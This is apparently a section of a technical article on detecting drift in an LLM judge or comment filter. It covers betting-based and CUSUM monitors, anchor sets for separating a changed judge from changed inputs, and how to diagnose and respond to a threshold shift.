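Two gamblers, one betting on flags and one on passes, have a combined error rate of 5% if each must reach 40. If the threshold falls by 0.2 with $\sigma = 1$, the flag rate rises to 58%, and the first gambler, growing at her average rate, reaches 40 after about 300 decisions. A single planned test with a known baseline needs about the same number, 310. With a 5% stake she needs about 550 decisions. With a 50% stake her wealth tends to shrink, even though the judge has changed. Practical methods therefore adjust the stakes based on the results so far.

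A long quiet period also delays detection. With a 20% stake, 500 decisions without a change typically reduce the gambler's wealth to about 0.00004 units, and she then needs nearly 1,200 decisions to detect the same shift. Smaller stakes lose less in quiet periods, but the delay can persist. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) shows that for one family of betting monitors, the delay grows at least in proportion to the time before the change.

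Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* that the remedy is to keep starting new gamblers. A new one enters with 1 unit at every step, and the monitor tracks either the gamblers' total wealth or the largest individual wealth. An alarm level of $1/\alpha$ then guarantees an average run length of at least $1/\alpha$. This guarantee is weaker than that of Ville's inequality. With an alarm level of 1,000, false alarms will still happen eventually, but the first will come after at least 1,000 decisions on average.

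### Separating a changed judge from changed cases

Li designed his monitor for teams that use an LLM judge to score an AI product. If the scores fall, either the product has become worse or the judge has become stricter. The comment filter's operator similarly has to work out whether the incoming comments or the filter has changed.

The monitor rescores one random anchor at regular intervals. It converts the judge's score $y$ and the frozen human label $h$, both between 0 and 1, into a gap:

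$$g = \frac{y - h + 1}{2}$$

The gap is 0.5 when the two agree and higher when the judge is more generous than the human. The original judge's average gap over the whole anchor set is the baseline $q_0$, so a judge that has always disagreed with people in the same way doesn't raise an alarm. Two gamblers then bet on each scoring criterion:

$$W^{\text{generous}}_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left[1 + \lambda_i\,(g_i - q_0)\right], \qquad W^{\text{strict}}_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left[1 + \lambda_i\,(q_0 - g_i)\right]$$

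Each gambler's stake $\lambda_i$ depends only on earlier results and is capped so that the gambler's wealth can't go negative. With $R$ criteria, the anchor alarm sounds when any gambler's wealth reaches $2R/\alpha$. Li used $\alpha = 0.1$, so the alarm level is 100 with five criteria and would be 20 for a filter with a single yes-or-no verdict.

A second monitor watches the live scores for falls in quality. The verdict depends on which alarms sound and when:

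- If neither sounds, the verdict is "none".
- If the anchor alarm sounds first, or within a guard window of $W$ items after the live alarm, the verdict is "judge".
- If the live alarm sounds and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within the guard window, the verdict is "system", meaning the product.

A worse product doesn't affect the anchors, but a changed judge can set off both alarms. The guard window allows time for the anchor alarm to go off if the other alarm goes off first.

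Li tested this on ratings of AI assistants' answers and then, without retuning anything, on ratings of summaries. One real change was the switch to another Gemini model described earlier. The other kept the original model but told it to reserve the top score for flawless work and to choose the lower score when in doubt. With 200 anchors and one anchor decision per five live items, the results were:

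| Outcome | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| False anchor alarms without any change | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| New model detected | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Median delay for the new model | 498 items | 555 items |
| Stricter prompt attributed to the judge, $W = 50$ | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt attributed to the judge, $W = 300$ | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Median delay for the stricter prompt | 370 items | 205 items |

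The monitor never attributed the new model's effect to the product, but that result was almost guaranteed because the new model was mostly more generous and the live monitor detects only falls. The 60 of 60 result may also slightly overstate the method's performance. Li's comparison with other detectors gives the same method 97%, probably because two of the alarms came before the change.

The stricter prompt is a better test of attribution because it did lower the live scores. But the product had also become worse in half of the 120 streams, and "judge" is still the right answer for those streams under the rule. So an operator who gets a "judge" verdict should fix the judge and then check the product again.

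Using too few anchors can produce a wrong diagnosis, which is worse than a slow alarm. In tests with 50 anchors and one anchor decision per 20 items, the judge was artificially made harsher, but the verdict was "system" in 48 of 60 streams on assistant answers and 58 of 60 on summaries. The live alarm went off long before the anchor alarm, so a team would have tried to repair a product that had nothing wrong with it.

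Li also tested Page–Hinkley, a relative of the CUSUM chart, after setting its alarm level on 60 unchanged streams. It kept false alarms to 8% and 3% on the two datasets, but detected the new model in only 8% and 40% of streams, and the stricter prompt in 65% and 100%. These results come from one detector tuned one way, and a chart set for smaller shifts might do better.

The whole arrangement cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every item, or around 70% with the widest guard window. The savings come from using a cheap judge for most live items. A filter that already judges every comment wouldn't save money this way, and adding one anchor per five comments would raise its cost by about a fifth.

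### Slow drift

Every change in Li's tests, real or artificial, was a sudden switch at item 300, so the tests don't show how quickly his monitor would detect a threshold that shifts by 0.01 a week.

In a rough calculation with 100 anchor decisions a week, $\sigma = 1$ and results that follow the trend exactly, the CUSUM chart with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$ raises an alarm after about 17 weeks, when the threshold has fallen by 0.17. A betting test with a constant 10% stake and an alarm level of 40 takes about as long if the drift starts when the test does. If the drift starts after a year without any, the betting test takes about 34 weeks from the start of the drift, while the chart still takes 17. Both methods compare each result with the original baseline, so they can catch a drift that comparisons with the previous month would miss.

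JMP's software manual *CUSUM Control Charts* also recommends these charts for gradual drift, but their best-known guarantee doesn't cover it. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (2026) notes that CUSUM is exactly optimal for a jump between two known distributions, a situation the paper describes as far too simple for practice.

Experiments on gradual change are less encouraging. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, compared ten detectors on 16 data streams. The detectors watch a classifier's error rate and generally did worse when the change was gradual. On one gradual stream, the share of changes that three common detectors missed depended heavily on which of three classifiers supplied the errors:

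| Detector | Changes missed |
|---|---|
| ADWIN, which compares newer with older results | 20–40% |
| CUSUM | 30–60% |
| DDM, which watches for a rising error rate | 40–80% |

Some of these misses may be late detections. Iovine and colleagues count the allowed delay from the onset of a gradual change, which is harder on slow detectors than counting from its completion, as *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) does. They also ran the main comparison with default settings.

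An anchor set makes the task easier because the cases stay the same. The benchmark still gives reason to doubt that a standard detector with default settings will catch slow drift. A sensible precaution is to add a small artificial drift to old results, run them through the monitor, and see how long the alarm takes.

### Four causes and the traces they leave

The same movement in the live flag rate can have several causes. Anchors decided with an empty context and memory, and again in the live state, help to tell them apart:

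| Cause | Live flag rate | Anchors, empty state | Anchors, live state | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The comments changed | Follows the new mix | No change | No change, unless context, memory or calibration carries the new mix | Reviewers compare old and recent comments |
| The supplier silently updated the model | Usually jumps | Jump at the same time | Jump at the same time | The old snapshot, if available, gives the old results |
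| Someone changed the prompt | Usually jumps | Jump after the edit | Jump after the edit | Restoring the old prompt reverses the shift |
| Exposure to past cases built up in context or memory | Often moves gradually | No change | Shift | Clearing the memory in a copy reverses the shift |
| Exposure entered the weights through retraining | Moves in steps | Step at each retraining | Step at each retraining | The earlier weights give the old results |

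The last two rows both describe accumulated exposure, but only the first of them disappears when the operator clears the memory. Two causes can also offset each other and leave the live flag rate unchanged, so a flat rate doesn't rule out any cause in the table.

The term "judge drift" can confuse the diagnosis because it has two meanings. Li uses it for a judge that has changed. *PromptOps* (2026) uses it for a fixed judge that agrees less with people because the cases or the application's policies have changed. The operator can't detect this second kind of drift with old anchors and needs newly labelled comments to find it.

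If the comments themselves seem to have changed, Zhou and colleagues' method can help show how. In one version, a language model proposes concepts that might separate recent texts from older ones, and the monitor bets on them. On three real datasets, monitors that learned what to look for detected shifts faster than fixed ones at the same false-alarm level.

A wrong diagnosis can waste a lot of work. In *What Changed?*, Oda (2026) compared responses to simulated changes. When the rule linking cases to labels changed, retraining raised accuracy from 60% to 86% in one type of stream and from 87% to 92% in another. When only the mix of cases changed, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy by just 0.2 percentage points. A hasty diagnosis can also be unreliable. In borderline simulations, a method that retested after every block of data committed to a diagnosis in 63% of runs, but those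 diagnoses were split almost evenly between the two possible ones.

### Narrowing the cause after an alarm

An anchor alarm shows, with a known risk of error, that the judge treats the old anchors differently. The alarm alone doesn't show whether the model, the prompt or the memory caused the change, whether the live comments have also changed, or whether the new threshold is better. The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the judge is stable, since Li's monitor missed the new model in ten of 60 streams on summaries.

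Good logs narrow down the possible causes of a shift. For each verdict, the operator should record the model version, the prompt, the cut-off, the retrieved precedents and the case's position in the context. In the CUSUM example, the sum moved away from zero in week 4. If the log shows a new prompt in week 4 and a model update in week 9, the prompt is the more likely cause, but this isn't certain because noise can move the apparent start of the shift by several weeks.

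The operator can then test each possible cause by changing one thing at a time in a copy of the system. Suppose the system now flags 56% of the anchors instead of 50%. If restoring the old prompt leaves the rate at 56% and clearing the memory brings it back to 50%, the memory is probably responsible. To detect a difference of that size 80% of the time, the operator needs about 1,080 decisions in each condition, more than the 1,000 charted before the alarm.

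Clearing the memory once could still mislead, for example if the supplier updated the model between the two runs. A stronger test is to let the copy refill its memory with ordinary cases. If the flag rate returns to baseline after the reset and climbs again as the memory fills, accumulated exposure is a much better explanation than an update. For a hosted model without a saved snapshot, the operator may have to identify a silent update by ruling out other causes. If the anchors still shift with the original prompt, settings and cut-off, an empty memory and no retraining by the operator, few explanations other than an update remain.

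### Restoring the old line or adopting the new one

Once the cause is clear, the operator has to decide where the threshold should be. At 10% prevalence, the fall from 1.5 to 1.34 makes the comment filter wrongly flag about 21 more acceptable comments and catch about five more violations per 1,000 comments. With false flags and missed violations weighted as they were earlier, 1.34 would be the right threshold if violations had risen to about 13% of comments. If violations had become rarer, the threshold should have risen instead.

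If neither the conditions nor the standard has changed, the operator should restore the old decision threshold. Depending on the cause, this might mean returning to an earlier model or prompt, clearing the memory, or moving the numerical cut-off. An LLM judge without a numerical cut-off may need a new prompt. *PromptOps* warns that a revision that fixes known failures can break cases the judge used to handle well, so the operator should rerun the whole anchor set, including the clear cases.

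The operator may instead decide that the new threshold is better, perhaps because threats have become more common or the organisation now wants to be stricter. Someone should then approve the change, write down the reason and tell the people whose comments it affects. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* describes a similar procedure. After an alarm, the team tunes a new set of scoring instructions, which must pass a manual review before use, and keeps the old set in case it has to go back.

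Some monitoring software resets its baseline by default. Oda's monitor, for instance, replaces its reference data with recent data after each alarm, which is convenient for detecting the next change. In a moderation system, this would make an accidental shift the new baseline without anyone approving it. The operator should keep the original baseline until someone decides whether to accept the shift, and then reconsider the borderline comments that the filter removed while its threshold was wrong.
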